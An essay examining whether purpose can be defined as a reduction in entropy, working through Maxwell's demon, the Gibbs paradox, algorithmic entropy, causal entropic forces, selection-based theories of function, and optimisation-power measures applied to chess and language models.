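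An observer who watches only the gas sees it gather on the left from any starting arrangement, and can accurately say that it has the goal of shrinking. An observer who also watches the demon's memory sees no fall in entropy and therefore no goal. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing what to leave out, and that agents don't exist by themselves. For example, a plant seems to grow because we count what appears each spring but not what lies on the ground each autumn, and a species seems to improve because we leave out the individuals that failed.

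The products of one process resemble one another, and another process can use this similarity as its source of order. Copied RNA led to cells in this way, and cells led to animals. This did not depend on observers, who were needed only to divide the history into agents.

According to Samengo, observers ascribe purpose to something that loses entropy only when the source of the order is hidden or too hard to represent, and the ascription predicts well enough to be useful. Thinking that a dog wants to bury its bone takes much less effort than tracking its neurons.

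Samengo imagines that the demon takes weekends off. "The gas wants to shrink" is then wrong two days in seven, and anybody who ignores the calendar is left with 0.86 bits of uncertainty about each day. If a rule about weekends takes 20 bits to state, it removes more than 20 bits of uncertainty after 24 days. Somebody who sees a hidden intention behind every event makes the opposite mistake and adds purposes that have no predictive value.

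This account of when we ascribe purpose seems more credible than the one-to-one correspondence, but it hardly needs entropy. A freezing pond loses entropy, but cold air is enough to explain the ice, so nobody needs to suppose that the pond wants to freeze. Saying that a thermostat keeps the room at 20 °C predicts what it will do when somebody opens a window, even if the room's entropy has stopped falling.

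### Does being able to name a goal show that there is one?

The converse step shows only that an observer can name a goal, which is easy to do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) points out that we can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that temperature as its goal, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour have a similar problem, because any behaviour is optimal if every outcome is worth zero.

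Requiring a verified fall in entropy excludes a motionless rock, but not cooling coffee or a marble that always rolls to the bottom of its bowl.

The converse also leaves out the flexibility that Samengo's essay started with, which is agents' ability to choose among actions and get round obstacles. The argument from lower entropy to a goal uses only the convergence of many states on a few. A footballer blocked by a defender can pass the ball, whereas the gas spreads through whatever space is open to it if somebody jams the door.

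Obstacles can also distinguish goals that lead to the same final state. The demon might want compressed gas on the left or a vacuum on the right. If the left chamber springs a leak to the outside, only a demon that wants compressed gas has a reason to plug it. Before the leak, the gas's entropy falls by the same amount whichever goal the demon has.

Samengo could reply that passing such tests just means that a description predicts well, and that having a goal amounts to nothing more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly holds that we should treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful. This view is reasonable, but it makes purpose depend partly on what the observer can calculate. For example, somebody who could follow all of the dog's neurons might be able to predict its behaviour without referring to its wish to bury the bone.

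*Agency in Physics* (2020) calls any system an "external agent" when we disregard the reasons for its behaviour, and regards this as only a way of talking. It calls a system an "independent agent" when its internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct, and gives human beings as an example. The gas is an agent only in the external sense, because it seems to have a wish only when we ignore the demon. Neither definition mentions entropy, though both still refer to us.

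### A boundary fixed by purpose

Worley accepted that the boundary is a free choice and added that it has to be "fixed, ironically, by telos" (Greek for an end or purpose), so a purpose determines what counts as the system.

If that purpose belongs to the system itself, the definition is circular. We would have to know what the gas was trying to do before we could draw the boundary we need to judge whether it was trying to do anything. If the purpose belongs to the observer, there is a regress, because the observer's purpose must also consist in lowering entropy within some boundary, which someone has to draw.

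Samengo faces the same regress, because observing goals is, in Samengo's description, also a goal-directed behaviour. Samengo places the observer of the self in the same brain as the self, but leaves open whether the two are the same. Douglas Hofstadter has suggested that a mind observing itself forms a "strange loop", and Samengo wonders whether this explains the self or just connects the parts left unexplained.

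A defender can avoid the circle by making purpose relative to a boundary, so that the gas is purposeful when the boundary excludes the demon's memory but not when the boundary includes it. Abel and colleagues say something similar about agency, which they define as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that judging whether something is an agent requires choosing a reference frame: where the boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They give Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or the surroundings.

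Speed also depends on the reference frame, but it is still real. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collide. Abel and colleagues, however, do not yet have a mathematical definition of their frames, and they leave open how to choose among them. Without a rule for choosing, the criterion can't settle a dispute between people who draw the boundary in different places, and settling such disputes was the main attraction of defining purpose physically.

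A rule for drawing the boundary that didn't mention purpose would solve this problem. Friston's Markov blanket is one candidate, but it permits too many boundaries. The door and the demon's sensor separate the gas from the memory, and the outer walls separate both from everything else, so either boundary qualifies as a Markov blanket. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose looking for the boundary that gives a system the most semantic information. This would narrow the choice, but only after someone had decided what counts as viability.

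*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) offers the most promising candidate. It defines an agent as an open system with "stable, self-defined and self-maintained causal borders" whose actions originate within it. A cell, for example, makes and repairs its own membrane, whereas a gas does not maintain its container. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) accepts that a system that determined its own boundary could end a related regress about what starts an action. But it treats this as a separate problem and takes the distinction between system and surroundings as given.

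Abel and colleagues also note that the apparent source of an action can depend on which variables the causal model includes. Still, the rule about self-maintained boundaries at least isn't circular, but it doesn't make the entropy criterion work. It excludes the torpedo, which doesn't maintain its own hull. It also puts a bacterium's boundary at its surface, and the entropy inside that surface rises as the bacterium grows.

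### Two kinds of argon

People who agree on the boundary can still disagree about the entropy inside it. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, starts with two gases at the same temperature and pressure, in equal amounts on either side of a partition. If somebody removes the partition and the gases are different, they mix and the entropy rises by

ΔS = nR ln 2,

where n is the total number of moles and R is 8.31 joules per kelvin per mole. If the gases are the same, they still mix, but the entropy doesn't change. How different the gases are makes no difference.

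Jaynes then imagines two kinds of argon, identical except that one dissolves in Whifnium, a substance nobody has discovered yet. Chemists today who mixed half a mole of each would record no change in entropy. Chemists who had Whifnium would record a rise of 5.76 joules per kelvin, although every atom followed the same path. Jaynes argues that neither group is wrong. They give the argon different entropies because they describe it differently.

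With a Whifnium membrane that let only one kind of argon through, a chemist could in principle get up to 1,730 joules of work from mixing the two kinds at 300 kelvin, using heat from the room. Anyone who didn't know there were two kinds would see heat turn into work while the argon seemed to stay the same, which would look like a violation of the second law.

Jaynes notes that the discovery of isotopes was very nearly a real case of this. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Completely separating a mole of it lowers its entropy by about 0.36 joules per kelvin, but a chemist whose description ignored isotopes would record no change. People running an enrichment plant have the same purpose under either description.

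Physicists disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Grad (1961) wrote that the proper choice of entropy depends on the investigator's interests, the phenomena and the precision available, and suggested that the belief in a single entropy might be theological in origin. McGlynn (2025), writing about how to teach the subject, finds Jaynes's treatment logically consistent. By contrast, *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that thermodynamic entropy is Boltzmann's entropy, which applies to an individual system and doesn't require an imagined collection of systems. But Boltzmann's entropy depends on somebody's choice of macrostates.

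Jaynes argues that once experimenters have chosen variables that give reproducible results, the entropy is settled by measurement and obeys the second law as long as they manipulate only those variables. But they choose the variables according to what they want to observe or control, so their purposes affect the result before anyone measures the entropy.

### The shortest description

Algorithmic entropy is an attempt to remove the observer's beliefs from the definition. Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a version that Péter Gács developed:

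S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is a coarse description of a system's state, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints this description, and π(x) measures how many exact states fit the description. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list or longer. The formula applies to one state at a time and doesn't require assigning probabilities.

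The length of the program depends on the computer, but switching computers changes it by at most the length of a translator between their languages. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even a 12-gigabyte translator would change the entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin.

They describe the demon in two steps, writing its memory first and the gas second:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

Suppose the gas has three molecules in positions 101, and the memory is blank, 000. The demon copies the positions, so memory and gas both read 101. This adds almost nothing to the total entropy, because a program can print the same string twice with hardly any extra code. The demon then uses its copy to reset the gas to 000. The gas has lost 3 bits of entropy and the memory has gained them. The demon can't simply reset the memory as well, because all eight possible starting positions would then lead to the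 same final state.

Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, lists three ways in which an agent can lower the entropy of something else without breaking the second law:

- It can release waste heat into the surroundings, as a refrigerator does.
- It can measure the thing and take the entropy into its own memory, as the demon does over both steps.
- It can use information it already has about the thing, as the demon does in the second step alone.

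In the last case, no other part of the world has to gain entropy. The total entropy of an agent A and a thing B is

H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B) − I(A;B).

The joint entropy of the demon and the system is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits before the demon's second step and 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 bits afterwards. The step uses up the mutual information between them. In the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, mutual information also gives controllers that measure the system their advantage over those that don't.

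Ebtekar and Hutter also imagine an organism that lives on these principles. It has a 120-bit memory, and it uses the blank part to clear a place in its surroundings and copy its genome there. It then swaps the clutter it has picked up for food, which is a patterned string from outside, and compresses that string to regain blank space. If the food too often has no pattern, the organism runs out of blank space and starves. This cycle is a precise example of what Samengo means by metabolism, and every step is reversible.

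Daniel C argues that entropy should be objective because it measures what an agent can still do. A demon with a thousand blank bits can record a thousand more bits about the gas, whatever anybody believes about its memory. When an observer learns what the memory contains, the observer's brain gains a physical record that could help clear the memory, so any change in the demon's capacity comes from more than a change in belief.

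Algorithmic entropy applies to individual states, unlike a measure of spread, but it still wouldn't identify a single shot as purposeful, because a ball in the goal does not have a noticeably shorter description than a ball by the corner flag. It is also impossible to prove that the algorithmic entropy of a particular state has fallen by much. A short program proves that the final entropy is low, but no computation can prove that the initial entropy was high. Ebtekar and Hutter can show that it was high only for most of the states drawn from a known probability distribution, so the argument depends on probabilities again.

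The formula also needs a coarse description. If x gave every particle's exact state, simple deterministic laws would hardly change its entropy, because a short program could calculate the later state from the earlier one. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore divide the possible states into cells and assume that the division is Markovian, meaning that once we know which cell a system is in now, knowing its earlier cells doesn't help predict where it will go next. Physicists still don't know in general when a real system has such a division, even an approximate one.

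This requirement leaves less to the observer than Jaynes's choice of variables does, since it concerns how the system behaves. It also suggests when to distinguish the two argons. Without Whifnium, the difference between them affects nothing and we can ignore it. Once a Whifnium membrane is present, the kind of argon affects where each atom goes, so a description that omits it is no longer Markovian. The exact size of the cells often doesn't matter. Halving their width in each of a molecule's three position and three momentum coordinates adds about 6 bits per molecule both before and after the demon acts, so the gas still loses the same amount of entropy.

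Algorithmic entropy therefore removes most of the observer's influence on how much entropy a thing has, but it doesn't determine which thing to measure. Physicists who use it can agree that the gas lost 6 × 10²³ bits and the demon's memory gained as many, but still disagree about whether the system is the gas alone or the gas and the demon together.

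## Stirred coffee, shuffled cards and failed attempts: purpose without lower entropy

Stirring sugar into cold coffee raises the entropy of the coffee, and nothing nearby has to lose any, so redrawing the boundary doesn't help much. Cases like this bear on the second half of the criterion, the claim that purpose requires lower entropy. Deacon and García-Valdecasas point out that purposeful acts often make entropy rise faster, as when someone stirs coffee so that sugar dissolves sooner, pulls brush out of a stream so that the water can flow, or chews food so that enzymes can reach more of it.

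### Sugar, rubble and warm rooms

Suppose a teaspoon of sugar, about 4 grams or 0.0117 moles, has dissolved but is still in the bottom fifth of the cup. Stirring gives every sugar molecule five times as much room, so the entropy of the coffee rises by

ΔS = nR ln 5 ≈ 0.0117 × 8.31 × 1.61 ≈ 0.16 joules per kelvin,

or about 1.6 × 10²² bits. (In a hot cup, cooling would hide this. The coffee might lose 1.5 joules per kelvin in half a minute, but it would do that whether or not anybody stirred it.)

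Demolition is a larger-scale example. If a crew knocks down a 1,000-tonne building whose centre of mass is 10 metres up, about 98 million joules of gravitational energy turn into heat, which at 20 °C raises entropy by about 335,000 joules per kelvin. Once the rubble has cooled to air temperature, its entropy is close to that of the standing building and if anything slightly higher. The crew may be clearing the site for something orderly, but people also demolish buildings only to prevent them from falling on someone.

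Heating a house is the most awkward of these cases for a defender of the criterion, because it raises the entropy of the thing it is meant to warm. Suppose a house needs 10 million joules to warm by one degree. Warming it from 10 °C to 20 °C raises its entropy by about 347,000 joules per kelvin, and cooling it back down in summer lowers its entropy by the same amount. One heat pump with one thermostat can do both jobs, but if the house is the system, the pump meets the criterion only when it cools the house. A defender could extend the boundary to include the garden, which loses heat to the pump in winter and so loses entropy, but cooling the garden is not the purpose of running the pump.

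Deacon and García-Valdecasas can count all these acts as purposeful because their test is whether work changes what would otherwise have happened, and speeding up a spontaneous change is enough. This test alone is far too broad, since a flood that sweeps the brush out of a stream also meets it. To exclude the flood, they have to rely on their requirement that the work benefit somebody.

The person stirring the coffee is a highly organised body that stays alive by exporting entropy, and a defender might cite this to save the criterion. But a person has to export entropy to do anything at all, and the same body does so during a sneeze or a fall downstairs. On this defence, everything a living person does would count as purposeful, and the criterion could not distinguish purposeful behaviour from the rest.

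### Will the sugar be dissolved in thirty seconds?

The best reply is to consider the predictability of the result instead of the entropy of the liquid. If the coffee has a 50 per cent chance of being evenly sweet in thirty seconds without stirring and a 99 per cent chance with it, stirring lowers the drinker's uncertainty about the result from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

These numbers make the reply look stronger than it is. In a still cup at room temperature, sugar takes weeks to spread by diffusion, so without stirring the drinker can be practically certain that the coffee will not be evenly sweet in thirty seconds, and the uncertainty is about zero. A hasty stir that works nine times in ten raises it to 0.47 bits.

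A defender can rescue the reply by varying the starting point. Suppose the dissolved sugar is equally likely to start in any of five equal layers of the cup. Stirring turns all five starting conditions into the same even mixture, which removes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty. The outcomes really do narrow, much as they do for a torpedo launched from many places.

However, the sugar's full entropy is the uncertainty about which coarse condition the cup is in plus the average uncertainty about the molecules once we know that condition. Stirring removes 2.3 bits in total from the first part but adds 2.3 bits to the second for each of 7 × 10²¹ sugar molecules. A defender can count stirring as a reduction only by ignoring the second part, which contains essentially all of the thermodynamic entropy. Worley meant the thermodynamic quantity, so this reply defends a different proposal. Diffusion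 also meets the revised criterion, because it brings the five starting conditions to the same end if the cup is left alone for long enough.

### Shuffling cards

Even the spread of outcomes rises when somebody shuffles cards. A new pack comes in a known order, so its entropy is zero. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, about 8 × 10⁶⁷, and if they are all equally likely, the entropy of the order is

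log₂ 52! ≈ 226 bits.

In a riffle shuffle, the dealer cuts the pack in two and interleaves the halves, so each of the 52 cards comes from either the left packet or the right. One riffle therefore adds at most 52 bits of entropy, and reaching 226 bits takes at least five. Dave Bayer and Persi Diaconis calculated in 1992 that about seven are enough for most purposes.

Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the roulette wheel as an example of a machine designed for purposelessness. On the spread reading, the wheel does lack purpose, because it scatters the ball. But a dealer who shuffles cards also randomises them, and does so deliberately. Someone who generates a 128-bit encryption key likewise wants all 128 bits of uncertainty, and has failed if an eavesdropper can predict some of the bits.

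A defender can reply that the dealer does narrow the outcomes, because every pack ends up "well shuffled", whether it came fresh from the box or from the end of a bridge hand. The dealer does reliably reach this target, but "well shuffled" doesn't describe the order of the cards. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce the factory order as any other particular order, and a cheat can memorise an order that looks thoroughly mixed. "Well shuffled" means that nobody at the table can predict the cards, so the condition the dealer reliably produces is one of high entropy.

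If that counts as a reduction, reaching equilibrium should count too, since gas leaking into a room and coffee cooling on a desk both reach it very reliably from many different starting conditions. Anyone who accepts this argument for the dealer has to accept it for the gas and the coffee, and so has to treat the ordinary approach to equilibrium described by the second law as purposeful.

Wentworth's decomposition separates the entropy of outcomes from their distance to a target. The dealer aims to reduce that distance, and the target is a deck in which all 52! orders are equally likely. For this target, the two quantities always add up to 226 bits, so the dealer can get closer to it only by raising the entropy.

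### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour might come from maximising the entropy of a system's possible futures.

They started from an ordinary entropic force. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have more arrangements available when they are coiled than when they are straight. At temperature T, the force on a system in macrostate X₀ is

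F(X₀) = T ∇S(X), evaluated at X₀.

The symbol ∇ means the slope, so the force points toward whichever nearby macrostates have more entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths. They took every path that the system could follow from its present state over the next τ seconds, and defined the causal path entropy as

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X),

where the integral runs over all those paths. This is Gibbs's formula with histories in place of arrangements. The causal entropic force is then

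F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀.

T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force, and τ sets its time horizon. The force pushes a system toward states from which more futures are possible.

One example is a particle in a row of five places with a wall at each end. At each step it stays put or moves to a neighbouring place, and every option the walls allow is equally likely.

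| Starting place | Path entropy over one step (bits) | Path entropy over two steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 5 (at a wall) | 1.00 | 2.29 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| 3 (the middle) | 1.58 | 3.17 |

With a horizon of one step, a particle at place 2 is not pulled toward the middle, because it has three possible moves both there and in the middle. A horizon of two steps does produce a pull, because the particle might reach the wall from place 2 and then have one fewer move.

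Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems:

- A particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point furthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. From upright, the cart can most easily send the pole to any other angle.
- A large disc stood outside a tube too narrow for it to enter. It knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc stuck inside. They modelled this on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows.
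- Two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string, which brought a distant object within reach. This copied a test of cooperation used with chimpanzees, rooks and elephants.

They reported that interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong compared with the system's energies and the horizon was longer than the system's timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle. They said the last two results were the first time a simple physical process had completed such animal tests.

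A defender of the entropy criterion can fairly point out that the particle can start anywhere in the box and ends near the middle, so the spread of its present positions falls while its possible futures multiply. But a pole with friction at its pivot also ends up in one position from any start, hanging straight down. The spread falls equally for the hanging pole and the balanced one, and only the variety of futures explains why the balancing looks clever.

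The theory also has serious problems. The physicist Hilbert Kappen argued in a 2013 comment that the force can vanish. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainties added at each step. If the random kicks are the same size wherever the system is, each step adds the same amount, so every starting point has the same path entropy and there is no force. The five-place row still has a force only because its walls remove some of the moves. Wissner-Gross and Freer do use random kicks of constant size, inside a bounded region, and they list three cases in which the force disappears: when the dynamics are the same everywhere, when the horizon shrinks to zero, and when nothing is random. If Kappen is right, that list is incomplete, and it is not clear that the printed equation explains why the pole goes up.

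Ordinary mechanics doesn't supply such a force either. Wissner-Gross and Freer added it by hand to the parts they chose. For the string puzzle they also set the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. They suggest that real agents might estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of their world. That is plausible, but an agent that does this and acts on the results is already a planner, and the theory then describes one goal a planner could have.

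Keeping many futures open is often a sensible aim, since money, health and an unblocked exit are useful for almost any purpose. But path entropy counts futures that happen to a system as well as futures it can choose. A canoeist drifting into rapids may have more possible paths than one on a calm lake, but less control over which one happens. Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, avoids this problem by counting only the information that an agent's actions can convey to its later sensors. Neither measure accounts for the point at which an agent uses an option. For example, a Pacific salmon gives up nearly all of its possible futures by swimming upstream to spawn, because it dies there.

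### Goals that nobody reaches

A hunter who misses a pheasant was still trying to hit it. Failed attempts are a problem for any definition that identifies purpose by results. The 1943 paper has this problem because it defines a goal as a "final condition" in which the behaving thing reaches a definite correlation with something else. The patient with cerebellar damage in the paper's own example spills the water and never reaches that condition.

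The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the paper, printed a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply and a rejoinder. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that on the paper's definition a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The paper used "correlation" only once and never defined it, and in the ordinary sense any two mutually related things are correlated. Taylor also disputed the claim that a system may reach a final condition, and doubted that anybody could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without quietly bringing in human purposes.

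In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback, quotes their main example, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis if mechanical sensors and controls, rather than a person, drove the car. They also extended their scheme to passive objects, so a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel could count as purposeful.

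The car is a good answer to the problem of missed targets. If the man dodges left and the car turns left after him, an observer can tell that it is pursuing him even if it never catches him. Such corrections are evidence of feedback whatever the final state, which is where a fall in entropy has to appear. The compass needle is a weaker example because it settles toward north as a marble settles in a bowl, and calling it purposeful gives up much of the distinction the word was supposed to make.

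The car example is less helpful when the target is missing. If the driver is chasing a man through fog, and the man turned off the road a mile back, the car's movements don't correlate with him and need not correlate with anything else. The philosopher Israel Scheffler later called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. People have spent years looking for the fountain of youth, but no final condition relates a searcher to a fountain that doesn't exist.

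In the rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose by what an agent wants and believes. The driver wants to hit the man and wrongly believes that the man is ahead. Taylor used "belief" broadly enough that someone whose chair collapses had believed it would hold, even without having thought about it. This account handles fog and fountains easily. However, it gives a bacterium purposes only if the bacterium has wants and beliefs in some very thin sense, and a physicist can no longer use a calorimeter to settle whether behaviour is purposeful. Taylor's account works better for people, though the cyberneticians' account is still more useful for torpedoes.

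### What past selection can explain

Some philosophers use a thing's history to explain how it can err without having beliefs. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because of the thumping noise they also make.

Wright meant this to cover artefacts as well as organs, but critics including Christopher Boorse found counterexamples. In one of Boorse's, a hose leaks gas, which knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring a history of natural selection. On their accounts, an organ's function is roughly what it did in ancestors that caused selection to favour it.

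On this view, a part can fail completely and keep its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a man whose damaged pineal gland cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, which is why we call the gland damaged. Very few sperm ever reach an egg, but reaching one is still the function of their tails, because the few that succeeded left descendants. A function doesn't have to lower entropy either. Chewing raises the entropy of food, but it has a function because selection favoured it.

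A trait's function can be hard to identify from its selection history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes how feathers may have spread first through mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped with flight. Some philosophers therefore consider only recent selection when assigning functions, which also explains why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. New traits, such as an antibody against a virus that no ancestor encountered, have no selection history, so Millikan let them derive their functions from the mechanisms that produce them.

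A search for unicorns is harder to explain, because no ancestor benefited from finding one. Perhaps the concept of a unicorn combines concepts of horses, horns and foreheads, each of which has the right kind of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that building concepts from others in this way has well-known difficulties, and that even some simple representations might refer to nothing.

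The standard objection to selection accounts concerns a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the molecules form an exact physical copy of a living person, called Swampman. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that Swampman's thoughts must be about something, since he has eyes and hands, eats the same food and laughs when tickled. Millikan's theory implies that they are not. It also implies that Swampman makes no mistake when he reaches for a glass and knocks it over, because his arm has no purpose.

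Millikan's defence is that the theory concerns what functions are in biology, which our hunches about the word don't decide, just as being able to recognise water doesn't make anyone an expert on its chemistry. This is persuasive for lightning, but less so for a working cell that chemists might one day assemble from scratch, or for the first self-maintaining chemistry on Earth, such as an autogen before it had made any copies.

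The entropy criterion has an advantage here because it needs no history, so a physicist could apply it to Swampman as easily as to anyone else. But propensity accounts have the same advantage without mentioning entropy. In 1987 John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that a part's function is an effect it is disposed to have that helps its owner survive. On this account, Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat. The damaged pineal gland is again a problem, because it isn't disposed to secrete anything.

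### Counting tendencies over many trials

A defender of the entropy criterion can borrow the idea of a disposition, and say that an act is purposeful if acts of its kind tend to narrow the outcomes, whatever happens on one occasion. Suppose balls kicked blindly at a wall are equally likely to hit any of 64 squares, an entropy of 6 bits. A player who aims at one square hits it one time in ten, and otherwise hits one of the 15 squares around it with equal chances. The entropy is then

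0.47 + 0.9 × log₂ 15 ≈ 4.0 bits.

Aiming has removed 2 bits of entropy even though nine in ten shots miss. This defence accounts well for ordinary failure and also explains why a good player's misses usually land near the target.

A definition of purpose based on tendencies works badly when a system tends to fail. If a patient with cerebellar damage spills the water every time, the outcome is perfectly predictable, and the definition implies that spilling is the goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau makes this objection to the whole family of theories that grew out of cybernetics, which identify a goal with a state that a system keeps returning to. A malfunctioning system returns to the wrong state, so these theories assign it the wrong goal.

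Bedau's larger objection is that pendulums and marbles in bowls also return to a state. Ernest Nagel and others had tried to exclude them by requiring more complicated machinery, and Bedau responds with more complicated pendulums. A pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature meets the requirement of at least two independent variables, and one with a steel bob above a magnet meets the requirement of two independent restoring forces. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent, since each responds only to the blood.

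Bedau concludes that the pendulum lacks purpose because it lacks value. If a marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the marble's rolling would have a purpose, although the marble would roll exactly as before. The entropy balance would also be unchanged, so no measurement of entropy could detect the difference. Failed attempts complicate this view as well, because a spilled glass of water benefits nobody. Bedau would have to count the good that such movements normally do, or would do if they worked, but selection accounts were meant to explain what "normally" means.

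When people search for something that doesn't exist, a defender of tendencies has to appeal to what would happen if it did. Sonar sweeps of Loch Ness have never found a monster, but if a large animal lived there, they would probably locate it from many starting points. So the searchers would tend to narrow outcomes in a world like ours that had a monster. This defence works only if the search method is good. A dowser who walks over dry fields with a forked twig would do no better than chance even if there were water underneath. The dowser therefore has no such tendency in any nearby world, but is still looking for water.

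## Chess programs and language models: artificial systems and their outputs

A computer's outputs, at least, are easy to identify. A chess program produces moves and a language model produces text, and we can count the bits in either. Worley also listed AI among the things that pass all three tests, so artificial systems should suit the entropy criterion well.

### The entropy of a megabyte

Suppose a computer writes a megabyte of text (8 million bits, or about two novels) over memory that held random data. The memory's entropy falls by at most 8 × 10⁶ bits, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per kelvin. If the computer uses 1,000 joules of electricity and the heat ends up in a room at 300 kelvin, it produces about 3.3 joules per kelvin of entropy, roughly 40,000 trillion times the reduction. (Landauer's limit would allow far less heat, but ordinary computers operate far above it.) Warming one gram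 of the chip's silicon by a thirty-trillionth of a degree would cancel the reduction. Choosing one of 32 legal chess moves takes only 5 bits, so the reduction is even smaller.

The entropy figures also don't depend on what the text is about. Filling the memory with a million copies of the letter "a" lowers its entropy as much as writing two novels does. A programmer could reverse one sign in a chess program so that it chooses moves that lead to a loss, and the computer would give off about the same heat. Measuring thermodynamic entropy therefore can't show what an output is for, so a defender of the criterion has to look at the output's effects.

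### Steering toward checkmate

Daniel C gives chess as an example of lowering entropy in this sense. A game can reach a huge number of middle-game positions, and a skilled player steers the game from many of them to positions where the opponent's king is trapped.

The chess ending with a king and rook against a lone king has 28,056 positions with the lone king to move, ignoring rotations and reflections of the board. In 2,796 of them the lone king can draw, mostly by taking the rook. The other 25,260 are lost for the lone king, including 27 that are already checkmate. With perfect play, the player with the rook can force checkmate from any of them in at most 16 moves. If the lost positions are equally likely at the start, the entropy of the position is 14.6 bits. At the end it is at most log₂ 27, or 4.8 bits, so the player removes at least 9.8 bits whatever the opponent does.

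But a player who gives the rook away to an opponent willing to take it also lowers the entropy. That leaves only the two kings, which have 462 possible arrangements, so the entropy falls by at least 5.7 bits. To tell good play from bad, we need to know which endings the player prefers.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, builds the preference into the measure. List the possible outcomes, count those that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got, and divide by the total. The optimisation power in bits is

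−log₂ (outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

A player who wants checkmate and achieves it has reached one of 27 such positions out of 28,056, which scores 10 bits. If the player loses the rook instead, the score is zero, because every position on the list is at least as good as that outcome.

Yudkowsky describes this quantity as negative entropy relative to a preference ordering, and notes that it can rise without breaking the second law. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it to the right setting means getting rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat sent into space. Nobody cares about the photon, so the entropy of everything that matters has fallen. This gives "outputs" the narrower meaning that the entropy criterion requires, but that meaning depends on what somebody wants. Wentworth's decomposition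 also requires a target to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

The number of bits depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, which can represent what we would expect if the agent did nothing. We got the 10 bits above by treating all 28,056 positions as equally likely. If we used random play as the default instead, and it ended in checkmate once in a hundred games, the same win would count as 6.6 bits.

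Optimisation power also measures success better than it measures trying. If two copies of a chess program play each other and one wins, the winner gets a high score and the loser gets zero, although both ran the same code. Averaging over many games would even out their scores. But a program that always loses to a stronger opponent would still score zero, even though it is trying to win as much as any other.

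A high score doesn't prove that anything was optimising either. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always lands heads. Saying that it always lands heads is simpler than saying that it wants to. Like Samengo, Yudkowsky thinks that the value of talking about goals depends on what the observer can predict. Talking about goals helps a beginner who plays a strong chess program and can't guess its next move but can be sure of losing. A program that looks up each move in a stored table of the rook ending scores the same 10 bits as one that works the moves out, and anyone with the table can predict every move.

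One reader of the post also objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of attempts a result took. Another described a case in which any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

### Getting back on track

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) emphasises recovery from disturbance rather than how improbable the result is. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes both the optimiser and the thing it changes.

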